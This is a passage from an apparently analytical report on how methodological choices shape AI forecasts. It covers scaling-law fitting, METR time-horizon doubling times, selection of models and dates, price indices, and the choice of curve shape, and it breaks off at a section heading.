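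Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely with algebra. They focused on the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each word or word piece inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues left these out of the parameter count, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. From DeepMind's list of model sizes, Pearce and Song derived the approximate rule

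N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embeddings. At 10 million the two are about equal, and at 1 billion the embeddings add less than 5%.

If the Chinchilla formula is true for total parameters, the best N is not an exact power of compute. On logarithmic axes it follows a curve that is steeper for small models than for very large ones. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, roughly Kaplan's range, and fitted a straight line to the best model sizes. Its slope was 0.74 with DeepMind's published values and 0.78 with the Epoch AI refit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues may therefore have described their own range quite well. The line became misleading when others extended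 it to models large enough for the embeddings to be negligible.

As a check, Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they excluded them.

Pearce and Song also explain a conflict over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's formula has no term for irreducible loss, E, so the whole loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.057, or 12% for every tenfold increase in compute. In the Chinchilla formula, only the part above E shrinks, with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's form to artificial Chinchilla data for small models, with embeddings excluded, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057. Kaplan's form fitted well over that range, so small models alone gave little reason to reject it.

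Counting explains the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, but only 0.13 to 0.17 of a total fall in the exponent of about 0.34 in the experiments of Porian and colleagues. Part of the reason is that Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began with the original 0.88. The simulation also includes models with under a thousand parameters, where embeddings far outnumber the other parameters. The experiments are better evidence about the other causes, because a simulation built on the Chinchilla formula has no warm-up or batches.

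### How many scaling laws anyone could re-run

These checks were possible because the original papers gave enough numbers, charts and training details to work from, which many papers don't. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and recorded what each one reported.

| Reported in the paper | Papers (of 51) |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| How the researchers trained the models | 40 |
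| What the variables in the formula mean | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

At most 17 of the 51 papers therefore released the original measurements for others to refit, and fewer may have supplied everything else. Fifteen didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute, the choice that contributed most to the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. Most papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50, and most of the 51 didn't test their law in any meaningful way.

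When Li and colleagues tried to fit the loss formula from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, every setting they tried gave the absurd result that the best amount of training data is a single data point. They suspect this is partly because the paper left out so much about its procedure.

Li and colleagues then measured how much such choices matter by varying them one at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, the data from Porian and colleagues, and new models of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

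The fitted optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depended on the range of ratios in the data. This is particularly worrying because researchers who sample only around the ratio they expect could easily "confirm" it. A law fitted only to models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimal ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and one fitted only to models with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. Removing the largest models also shifted the optimal ratio substantially.

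Li and colleagues also compared a learning rate tuned for each model with several fixed rates, and the fitted laws differed widely. One fixed rate gave the closest fit of all, although it was the best setting only for the largest models. Pooling the runs from all the learning rates gave nearly the same law as tuning the rate for each model.

On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search for the best fit that began at DeepMind's published values ended almost exactly where it began, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit elsewhere. A replicator who started from the published values could therefore have "reproduced" them along with their mistake.

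Changing how error was measured affected the fitted law less than most of the other changes did, but still produced a wide range of recommended model sizes. Many search algorithms gave similar results. Excluding embeddings from the compute total had little effect, but excluding them from the parameter count changed the law substantially on the data from Porian and colleagues, and the difference grew with scale.

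These experiments are better evidence of how sensitive the fits are than of which choices are right. Li and colleagues often judge a result by how close it comes to the law that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. That is a poor standard because one of the three published versions of that law came from a search that stopped early.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even when a researcher reports every setting and runs the search properly, the data can support more than one forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for values of E, A, B, α and β that match the data at least as well as the standard Approach 3 fit but predict different losses at larger scales.

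The study used four published datasets: 123 runs from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from an open project called Delphi. For each dataset, the researchers ran the usual search from 3,125 starting points and recorded the lowest fitting error. They then searched for the highest and lowest forecasts among all sets of fitted values whose error was no greater than that. Each forecast was for 300 times the dataset's largest training budget, at 20 tokens per parameter.

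Under the most pessimistic fit, reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic one, depending on the dataset. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a 14-fold difference would equal nearly two years of growth, and a 146-fold difference about three and a half.

However, these ranges reflect two problems. The data can't distinguish between some of the fits, and the standard search doesn't find the best one. The error of the fit it selects was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, so the range includes alternatives that a better search would rule out. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range. The 14-fold and 146-fold figures therefore describe the uncertainty left by the usual procedure, some of which better optimisation would remove. But Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to find the extreme forecasts and may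 have missed some, so the range for any given fitting error could be wider than they report, but not narrower.

To find the true minimum, they developed a search that comes with a guarantee. It begins by rewriting the formula as

L = E + C₁ × r₁^s₁ + C₂ × r₂^s₂

Here r₁ is e^(−α), C₁ is the size term for the smallest model in the data, and s₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's size to that smallest size. The last term is defined the same way for tokens. In this form, raising E, C₁, C₂, r₁ or r₂ never lowers the predicted loss of any model in the data.

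This makes it easy to check whole ranges of values together. A "box" gives each of the five a lower and an upper limit. Setting all five to their lower limits gives the box's lowest prediction for a given model, and setting them to their upper limits gives the highest. If these predictions are 2.5 and 2.7 and the model's measured loss is 3.0, every combination in the box misses by at least 0.3. (The actual method compares logarithms of losses, but the reasoning is the same.) Adding up the unavoidable penalties for all the models gives a lower bound on the total error for any combination in the box.

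The search then repeats a simple routine:

1. Pick the box with the smallest minimum error and cut it in half.
2. Test a few points in each half, and keep the best fit found so far.
3. Throw away any box whose minimum error is worse than that fit.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

Like the usual search, this one returns the best fit it finds, but it also proves an upper bound on how much better any other fit within the starting limits could be.

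A variant calculates a prediction envelope, the range of forecasts from all fits whose error is within a tolerance of the minimum. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest forecast, discards those that can't contain a good enough fit, and keeps dividing the rest until it has an upper limit. It then finds the lower limit the same way. The computation required rises steeply with the number of values to fit. Each limit took less than a minute for a formula with three values, but equally tight envelopes for the five-value Chinchilla formula exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so the real-data ranges don't have guaranteed limits.

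For their guaranteed example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten synthetic losses with 2% noise from a curve designed to be ambiguous, and fitted L = E + A/C^α, where C is compute. They found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data, the fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Better optimisation can't remove this ambiguity, because both fits are certified to be within 1% of the minimum error. The example shows that the problem can occur, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

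It also shows a limit of the envelope that gets little attention in the paper. An envelope covers uncertainty about the values in a formula, but not about whether the formula is right. At the target scale, the envelope runs from a loss of 0.12 to 0.24, while the curve that generated the data gives about 0.045. The fitted formula can't reproduce that curve, which changes slope partway and has no floor.

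Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the shortcut Czech and colleagues recommend, searching over α and β only, works for squared errors in the loss itself but doesn't carry over directly to the usual error measure, which uses logarithms. They have found that the usual measure extrapolates better, but they offer this only as an anecdotal observation.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do. To predict a benchmark score, a forecaster needs a second curve relating loss to the score, and its shape depends on the benchmark's scoring rule.

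In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to be absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. A year later, as Li and colleagues recount, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such jumps could come from the metric. Progress looked sudden when measured by accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but smooth and predictable when measured by the number of wrong tokens.

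To see how this happens, suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and mistakes are independent.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step, while the chance of a completely correct answer stays near zero for three steps and then rises sharply. Both columns are valid descriptions of the same model. Partial credit better shows whether training is making steady progress, but the chance of a completely correct answer matters more to someone who needs a working phone number or line of code.

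Switching to a smooth metric therefore doesn't remove the forecasting problem for people who need the whole answer to be correct, and it may even make the problem look easier than it is. If L is the average loss on the tokens of a correct answer, the model's chance of producing all k of them is e^(−kL). An error of 0.04 in the loss, the amount that rounding β added to the Chinchilla prediction, would change the chance of a correct answer by a third for ten tokens and by a factor of about 55 for a hundred.

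Results on real tasks are mixed. Li and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 work, in which loss predicted performance on another task, but also a study by Neumann and Gros (2022), who could fit a power law to the playing strength of game-playing systems but not to their test loss. Small experiments offer limited help because, as Porian and colleagues note, most of the abilities people want to forecast don't appear in small models. Researchers can fine-tune these models on a task to get a measurable score, but the extra training may break the regular pattern that made the loss predictable.

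## Choosing which models and dates enter the trend

A forecaster who fits a trend over time usually chooses the models after seeing their scores, unlike the designer of a scaling-law experiment. The forecaster can therefore easily choose a start date or selection rule that gives a striking result, and most such choices have a reasonable justification.

### Three start dates, three speeds

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for the 50% time horizon over three periods, all running to late 2025.

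| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If horizons had grown at a constant rate since 2019, the three rows would differ only by noise. The spread could mean that growth sped up, in which case the late start gives a rate close to the current pace and the early start averages that pace with a slower past. It could also be noise, because a short window contains few models, and one low score near its beginning or one high score near its end makes the whole line steeper. An analyst who starts the line where the points begin to look steep will tend to find fast growth even if the underlying rate never changed.

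Some evidence suggests that growth really did speed up. Kwa and colleagues had already pointed to faster growth from 2024 in their original paper, so models released since that paper partly test a window chosen without them. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, treats the speed-up as real and estimates current growth at about tenfold a year. It attributes the speed-up to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it predicts will reach its limits in 2026 or 2027. As a check, it cites the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is useful support, though a change in the mix of benchmarks may explain part of the index's speed-up.

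Windows are also easy to mix up, and the post seems to have labelled two of them a year too late. It gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone, but METR's table has 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024.

Commenters under the post were less convinced. One thought the 80% horizons had stayed flat after GPT-4, risen rapidly up to o3 and then returned to the earlier slope. Another relayed a suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

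### Six models by hand

Six of METR's January values are enough to reproduce most of the spread. Days are counted from the release of GPT-4, and the last column is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes.

| Model | Release date | Day | Horizon (minutes) | Doublings above 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
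| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The least-squares slope takes four steps:

1. Average the days (690) and the doublings (6.23).
2. For each model, subtract these averages from its own two values. GPT-4 is 690 days and 4.42 doublings below average, and Opus 4.5 is 296 days and 2.10 doublings above.
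3. Multiply each model's two differences together and add up the products, which gives 4,044. Then square the differences in days and add those up, which gives 616,790.
4. Divide the second sum by the first. The result is 153 days per doubling.

GPT-4 contributes about three quarters of both sums, so the fit is close to a comparison between one model from 2023 and a cluster from 2025. Without GPT-4, the average day becomes 828, the sums fall to 386 and 45,470, and the doubling time falls to 118 days. If Opus 4, which scored below o3, is also removed, the sums are 370 and 44,490 and the doubling time is 120 days.

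So dropping one old model changes the answer by 35 days, while dropping one recent model changes it by two.

The estimate from the shorter window is also much less certain. The standard formulas give a 95% interval of 129 to 187 days for all six models and 76 to 257 days for the five from 2025. The second interval includes METR's long-run figure of 196 days, so these five models alone are not enough to conclude that growth has sped up.

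Growth may have been fastest between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, a pattern that isn't visible in METR's three windows. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, which is a doubling every 80 days. If growth were speeding up steadily, a trend starting in 2025 should give a shorter doubling time than one starting in 2024, but it gives 118 days against 89. This fits what the commenter thought, although the uncertainty intervals are too wide to settle it.

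These values also predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Cutting all five 2025 models by 20% would lengthen the six-model doubling time to 161 days. The line fitted to those five alone would shift down, but its doubling time would stay at 118 days.

### Record-setting models

Many forecasters keep only record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier release. They usually do this, with good reason, because they want to know what the best system can do at a given date, and including the small, cheap models released in the same month would lower the trend line. Still, no single rule is obviously right, which is partly why Epoch AI prepared its index data in four different ways before comparing curves.

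A measured score is partly luck, so a rule that keeps the highest scores favours lucky models, and this bias grows with the number of models compared. Suppose the true frontier doubles every 196 days and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly what METR's interval for GPT-5 implies. At the start of a two-year period, two equally good models come out, and the higher of their scores is too high by 0.28 doublings on average. At the end, ten equally good models come out, and the highest score is too high by 0.77 on average. The chart then shows a rise of 4.21 doublings instead of 3.72, and the doubling time appears to be 173 days.

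This overstates the problem for METR, because all the models it tests share much of their error, and picking the top score does not select for shared error.

A strict record rule also depends on tiny differences. Opus 4 missed the record with 101 minutes against o3's 121, but it could easily be the better model, because their 95% intervals overlap widely (58 to 170 minutes for Opus 4 and 74 to 201 for o3). The November 2023 version of GPT-4 qualifies by six seconds, since METR puts it at 3.6 minutes and the original at 3.5. Adding this barely improved model to the six shortens the doubling time from 153 days to 138, because the climb to the 2025 scores then seems to start eight months later.

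Ordinary least squares gives every point equal weight, so a company that updates its models often has more influence on the trend line than one that updates them once a year. Five near-identical versions of one model can affect the line more than a single better model. An analyst can limit this by keeping one version per model family or by giving each family the same total weight. Both methods require a definition of a model family, which the analyst should also report.

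### Ten models with "gpt" in their names

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about economics, but one chart projects METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2030. The supplement shows an unusual selection rule. The line was fitted to only ten of the 32 models, those whose names in METR's file contain "gpt".

The rule doesn't select models by capability, or even by developer. It leaves out o3, which OpenAI also made. It also leaves out GPT-3, presumably because METR's file lists that model under another name. It keeps gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Five of the ten selected models are versions of GPT-4, counting GPT-4o.

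The rule has little effect on the estimated doubling time. The ten models give about seven months, and a fit to all 32, which O'Neill and colleagues report elsewhere in the supplement, gives 6.8 months (95% interval 6.0 to 7.8). Readers can check this comparison only because the supplement lists the ten models.

The choice of reference model affects the headline numbers more. The chart shows AI in 2030 at roughly 5,000 times the level of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. If growth started from GPT-5's score and doubled every seven months, it would reach about 600 times that score by the end of 2030. The chart's multiple of 200 is lower because the projection follows the fitted line, and GPT-5 scored well above that line. Any projection expressed as a multiple of GPT-5 therefore depends partly on how far GPT-5 was from the trend.

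A companion chart in the same paper compares the doubling times of 12 AI measures, from training compute to patents. O'Neill and colleagues began with 298 candidate series and kept 158 that passed several tests, including a positive doubling time, a reasonably narrow interval and an R² of at least 0.5 for an exponential fit. They then picked 12 as representative. Because the tests excluded any series that was flat, falling or erratic, the chart can't support the paper's broader claim that AI is growing exponentially across many dimensions, though the individual doubling times may be accurate.

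### What the new task suite changed

METR's January table came with a new version of the measurements, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks to the original suite, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
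|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The apparently perfect replication in the first row partly reuses the same data. METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because running them on the new system would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Instead, it combined their old horizons with the new ones. These three models form the early end of the trend line, so nobody knows how the new tasks would change the trend before 2023.

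The other two rows are a fairer comparison, although the two editions don't include exactly the same models. (METR describes the change since 2023 as progress being 20% more rapid. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.)

METR published old and new horizons for all six models, so the two suites can be compared on the same set. The models' doubling time is 182 days on the original suite and 153 days on the new one. For the five models from 2025, it falls only from 122 days to 118, so nearly all of the difference comes from the wider gap between GPT-4 and the later models. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

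METR attributes the shift mainly to the tasks, which it thinks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and to random variation between runs. Its software tests mostly support this, since each of three models had almost the same horizon on the new suite under Vivaria and Inspect. On the original tasks, though, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, with GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes compared with 6.0 under Inspect. The move from Vivaria to Inspect may therefore explain part of the fall in older scores.

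The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old task suite to 131 days with the new one, just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes the results to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks in the new suite were already in the old one. Because the suites overlap so much, the shift is more notable than it would be if they were independent.

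Combining horizons from different editions can change the trend. Using the old horizon of 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and the new horizons for the other five models gives a doubling time of 171 days instead of 153.

### Where time is centred

A trend also needs an origin for its time axis, the date that counts as zero. For a straight line, the choice makes no difference. If the line is y = a + bt, and t′ = t − c counts time from a later date, then

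y = (a + bc) + bt′

The slope is the same, the intercept absorbs the shift, and every forecast is identical.

For some curved trends, however, changing the date that counts as t = 0 changes the shape of the fitted curve. For example, adding a term t·ln(t) allows for growth that speeds up gently. This term bends most sharply near t = 0 and gets straighter as t increases, so moving the origin changes how the bend is spread over the data.

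A paper that fits a trend with a t·ln(t) term has to give its time origin, or nobody can reproduce the forecast. Suppose a quantity stands at 0, 2 and 6 doublings in years 0, 2 and 4. The curve y = a + bt + c·t·ln(t) can pass exactly through all three points wherever the origin is. If t is counted from one year before the first point, the curve reaches 17.1 doublings in year 8. If t is counted from ten years before, it reaches 18.9, so the forecast quantity is 3.6 times as large even though the data, the formula and the quality of the fit are the same.

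Averaging over time involves a similar choice, between trailing and centred averages. A trailing average covers the most recent period, such as the last 12 months. On a straight rising trend, it equals the value at the middle of that period, so it lags by half the period's length. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a 12-month trailing average of its logarithm gives the trend's level six months ago, which is 45% below its present level. A centred average covers equal periods before and after each date, so it has no lag on a straight line. But a 12-month centred average can't be calculated for the latest six months, because it would need data from the future.

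When growth is speeding up steadily and the data points are evenly spaced, the slope of a line fitted to the last two years matches the growth rate of a year ago.

### The same choices in prices and algorithms

Rolling windows can reverse a conclusion. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for improvements in the models. Within a window of several months, it relates the logarithm of each price to the model's estimated capability and the month, and keeps only the change between the last two months. It then moves the window forward one month at a time, repeats the estimate, and chains the changes together.

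Zhu calculated the index per token and per completed task. A task can get more expensive while tokens get cheaper, because reasoning models use more tokens. These are the annual rates in the September 2026 version of the paper, converted to percentages. Every series ends in August 2026.

| Window | Price per token | Price per task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −39% (from July 2024) | +63% (from September 2025) |
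| 13 months | −52% (from January 2025) | −60% (from March 2026) |

With the shorter window, the price per token falls while the price per task rises. With the longer one, the price per task falls faster than the price per token. Different start dates explain part of the reversal. A 13-month window uses up the first 12 months of the series before it produces a change, which leaves only five monthly changes for tasks.

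Zhu chose the seven-month window using a rule set in advance, which required at least 12 shared points. This guards against picking the more interesting answer, but 11 monthly changes are still too few to be informative. A November 2026 revision withdraws the per-task result because every interval includes zero.

Six of the ten benchmarks that the paper uses to link old and new models worked differently for models from different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in price per token shrank from 52% a year to about 21%. The six benchmarks had supplied much of the measured distance between generations of models. A trend depends on those distances, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the trend is stable.

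Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates include reductions of about 3-fold, about 6-fold, and 16- to 60-fold a year. Over two years, the lowest estimate compounds to a 9-fold reduction and the highest to a 3,600-fold one.

The lowest of these estimates comes from older work on language models' prediction errors, while the higher ones use benchmark scores. The rate also depends on which models are included. Finding the smallest later model that matches an old score usually gives a faster rate than tracking the best model of each year. But that method favors small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, because it doesn't count the larger models' training compute.

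The start date has little effect on the highest estimate. Some of its scores for older models were themselves estimates of unclear origin, so the same source also reports a version that begins in July 2024. The median in that version is a factor of about 17 per year and the weighted average is about 71, close to the original 16 and 60. In both versions, the weighted average is about four times the median.

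## Choosing the shape of the curve

Two forecasters who agree on every model and date can still draw different curves through the points. The curves may look almost the same on the chart but give very different forecasts.

### The candidate curves

In the next table, y is the quantity on the vertical axis and t is time. The fit determines the other letters.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
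| Straight line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Separate lines | One straight line for each of two groups of models | Two steady rates, perhaps with a jump between them |
| Line with a break | A straight line whose slope changes at one date | A steady rate that changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Yearly gains that grow more and more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Yearly gains that grow by the same amount each year |
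| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Growing gains if p is above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinity at the date t₀ |
| S-curve | y = a + L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Gains that grow until the date m, the inflection point, and then shrink to nothing |

The meaning of a curve's shape also depends on the axis. On METR's logarithmic chart, a straight line means that the horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve would mean that its growth rate is growing exponentially too.

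Suppose the best model's horizon is 1 minute in year 0, 4 minutes in year 1 and 32 minutes in year 2, which is 0, 2 and 5 doublings from the year 0 value. The straight line below is the least-squares fit and comes within a third of a doubling of each point. The other five curves pass through all three points.

| Curve | Doublings after t years | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 9/(1 + 2^(3 − 2t)) − 1 | 7 | 7.9 |
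| Straight line | 2.5t − 0.17 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Line with a break at year 1 | 2t, then 3t − 1 | 8 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1.5t + 0.5t² | 9 | 20 |
| Exponential | 4 × (1.5^t − 1) | 9.5 | 26.4 |
| Hyperbola | 60/(6 − t) − 10 | 10 | 50 |

One year past the data, the forecasts range from 2 hours to 17 hours. Three years past it, the S-curve gives 4 hours, the quadratic gives nearly nine working years, and the hyperbola gives two billion calendar years. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 6. Goodness of fit can't be used to choose between the five curves because they all fit the data perfectly. Real charts have more points, but they also have noise, so several curves can still fit about equally well.

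### Raw minutes or logarithms

An analyst can compare curves fairly only by fitting them all the same way. In 2025 a forum post claimed that a hyperbola, with a singularity in the near future, fitted METR's data better than exponential growth. The reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, traced this result to the code, which fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms.

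A fit to logarithms treats a twofold miss as equally bad at one minute and at one hour. A fit to raw minutes concentrates on the newest models, whose horizons are the longest. The original post then measured both curves' errors on the raw scale, which favoured the hyperbola. These are the total squared errors on that scale when each curve is fitted both ways:

| | Fitted to raw horizons | Fitted to logarithms |
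|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola | 0.21 | 6.9 |

The post had compared 0.21 with 1.29, which was not a like-for-like comparison. Exponential growth fits better in both of the comparisons that are, and the original poster accepted the correction. The reply also included fits of a double exponential and an S-curve. Both seemed to fit the data about as well as the exponential, but beyond the data the double exponential predicts much faster growth and the S-curve much slower growth.

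### Epoch AI's test on later data

A better way to compare curves is to see how well each one predicts models that came out after its last data point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for the first eight curves in the table above, using four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes it back to March 2022;
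- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built with item response theory from individual questions in several benchmarks;
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between records instead of holding the score flat until the next record. The last method prevents a burst of small releases from looking like fast progress.

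Epoch tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, scored its predictions for later ones, then added the next data point and repeated the process. For the index, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch had decided in advance to use errors over the following six months as its main measure. It then dropped single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily values, to see whether a different curve would rank first.

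On the first three measures, progress sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three. Reasoning models start with a jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The broad conclusions were the same for all four preparations.

Three of the four measures show acceleration, but the measures overlap, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent measures. FrontierMath, for example, is in both the capabilities index and the mathematics index. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically checking their answers and rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

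Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch couldn't establish a precise growth rate. The test also provides little evidence about a future slowdown, because Epoch didn't include an S-curve and restricted the quadratic and most of the other curved shapes so that they could only speed up.

The WeirdML result is weak too, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch suggests that progress on WeirdML may have shown no speedup because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch offered it after seeing the result.

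### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the index part of this analysis. A line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and a line through the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

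The slope of 6 depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next non-reasoning model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Refitting the line to Epoch's published scores without GPT-4 gives 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Dropping the first reasoning model, o1-mini, changes the slope for reasoning models only from 14.2 to 13.9.

Without GPT-4 in the fit, reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times. Epoch had a good reason to start with GPT-4, which it considers the first truly frontier model in the dataset. But in the refit, non-reasoning models were also improving quickly from early 2024, which complicates the claim that reasoning caused the speed-up.

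### The S-curve hypothesis

All of these curves assume that progress will continue at its present rate or faster. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a levelling-off about equally well. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve in their original paper but put its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

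horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

to the raw horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. Here γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic curve. The inflection point came out as 6 June 2025, so on this curve the fastest growth in minutes was already over.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate version, in which a model's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing quickly as long as new ones take over, and levels off when new ones stop appearing. On this account, the apparent exponential is a series of separate breakthroughs.

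They compared the curves by mean squared error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve's error is about a twelfth of the exponential's, but the comparison is unequal in the same way as in the dispute over the hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to minimise exactly this error, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In the hyperbola dispute, refitting the exponential to raw horizons alone cut its error by about the same factor.

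An error of 27 means the curve is typically off by about 5 minutes, which is roughly the original GPT-4's time horizon on that task suite. The comparison therefore barely tests how well the curve fits models from before 2024.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also note that their two-part models have more parameters, and that they had too little data to hold any back, so they evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it. They say they aren't trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The later conference version has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which goes well beyond what this evidence can support.

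Later measurements count strongly against the single S-curve. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. o3 and GPT-5, the models released just before and after the fitted inflection point in June 2025, had horizons of 110 and 138 minutes on the original task suite, so the ceiling should be roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours. Scaling the ceiling by GPT-5's increase on the newer task suite would raise it only to about six and a half hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in its list of S-curves that people predicted too early.

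This doesn't refute the two-part model, whose forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. By then the best models had horizons near or beyond 16 hours, the longest that METR could measure reliably. One estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, could fit a levelling-off, but another, of over 270 hours, could not.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored half a point above Epoch's straight line for reasoning models on the capabilities index. The index had therefore shown no sign of levelling off by the date when the boost from reasoning begins to slow in the two-part model.

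### Four curves that METR's data can't tell apart

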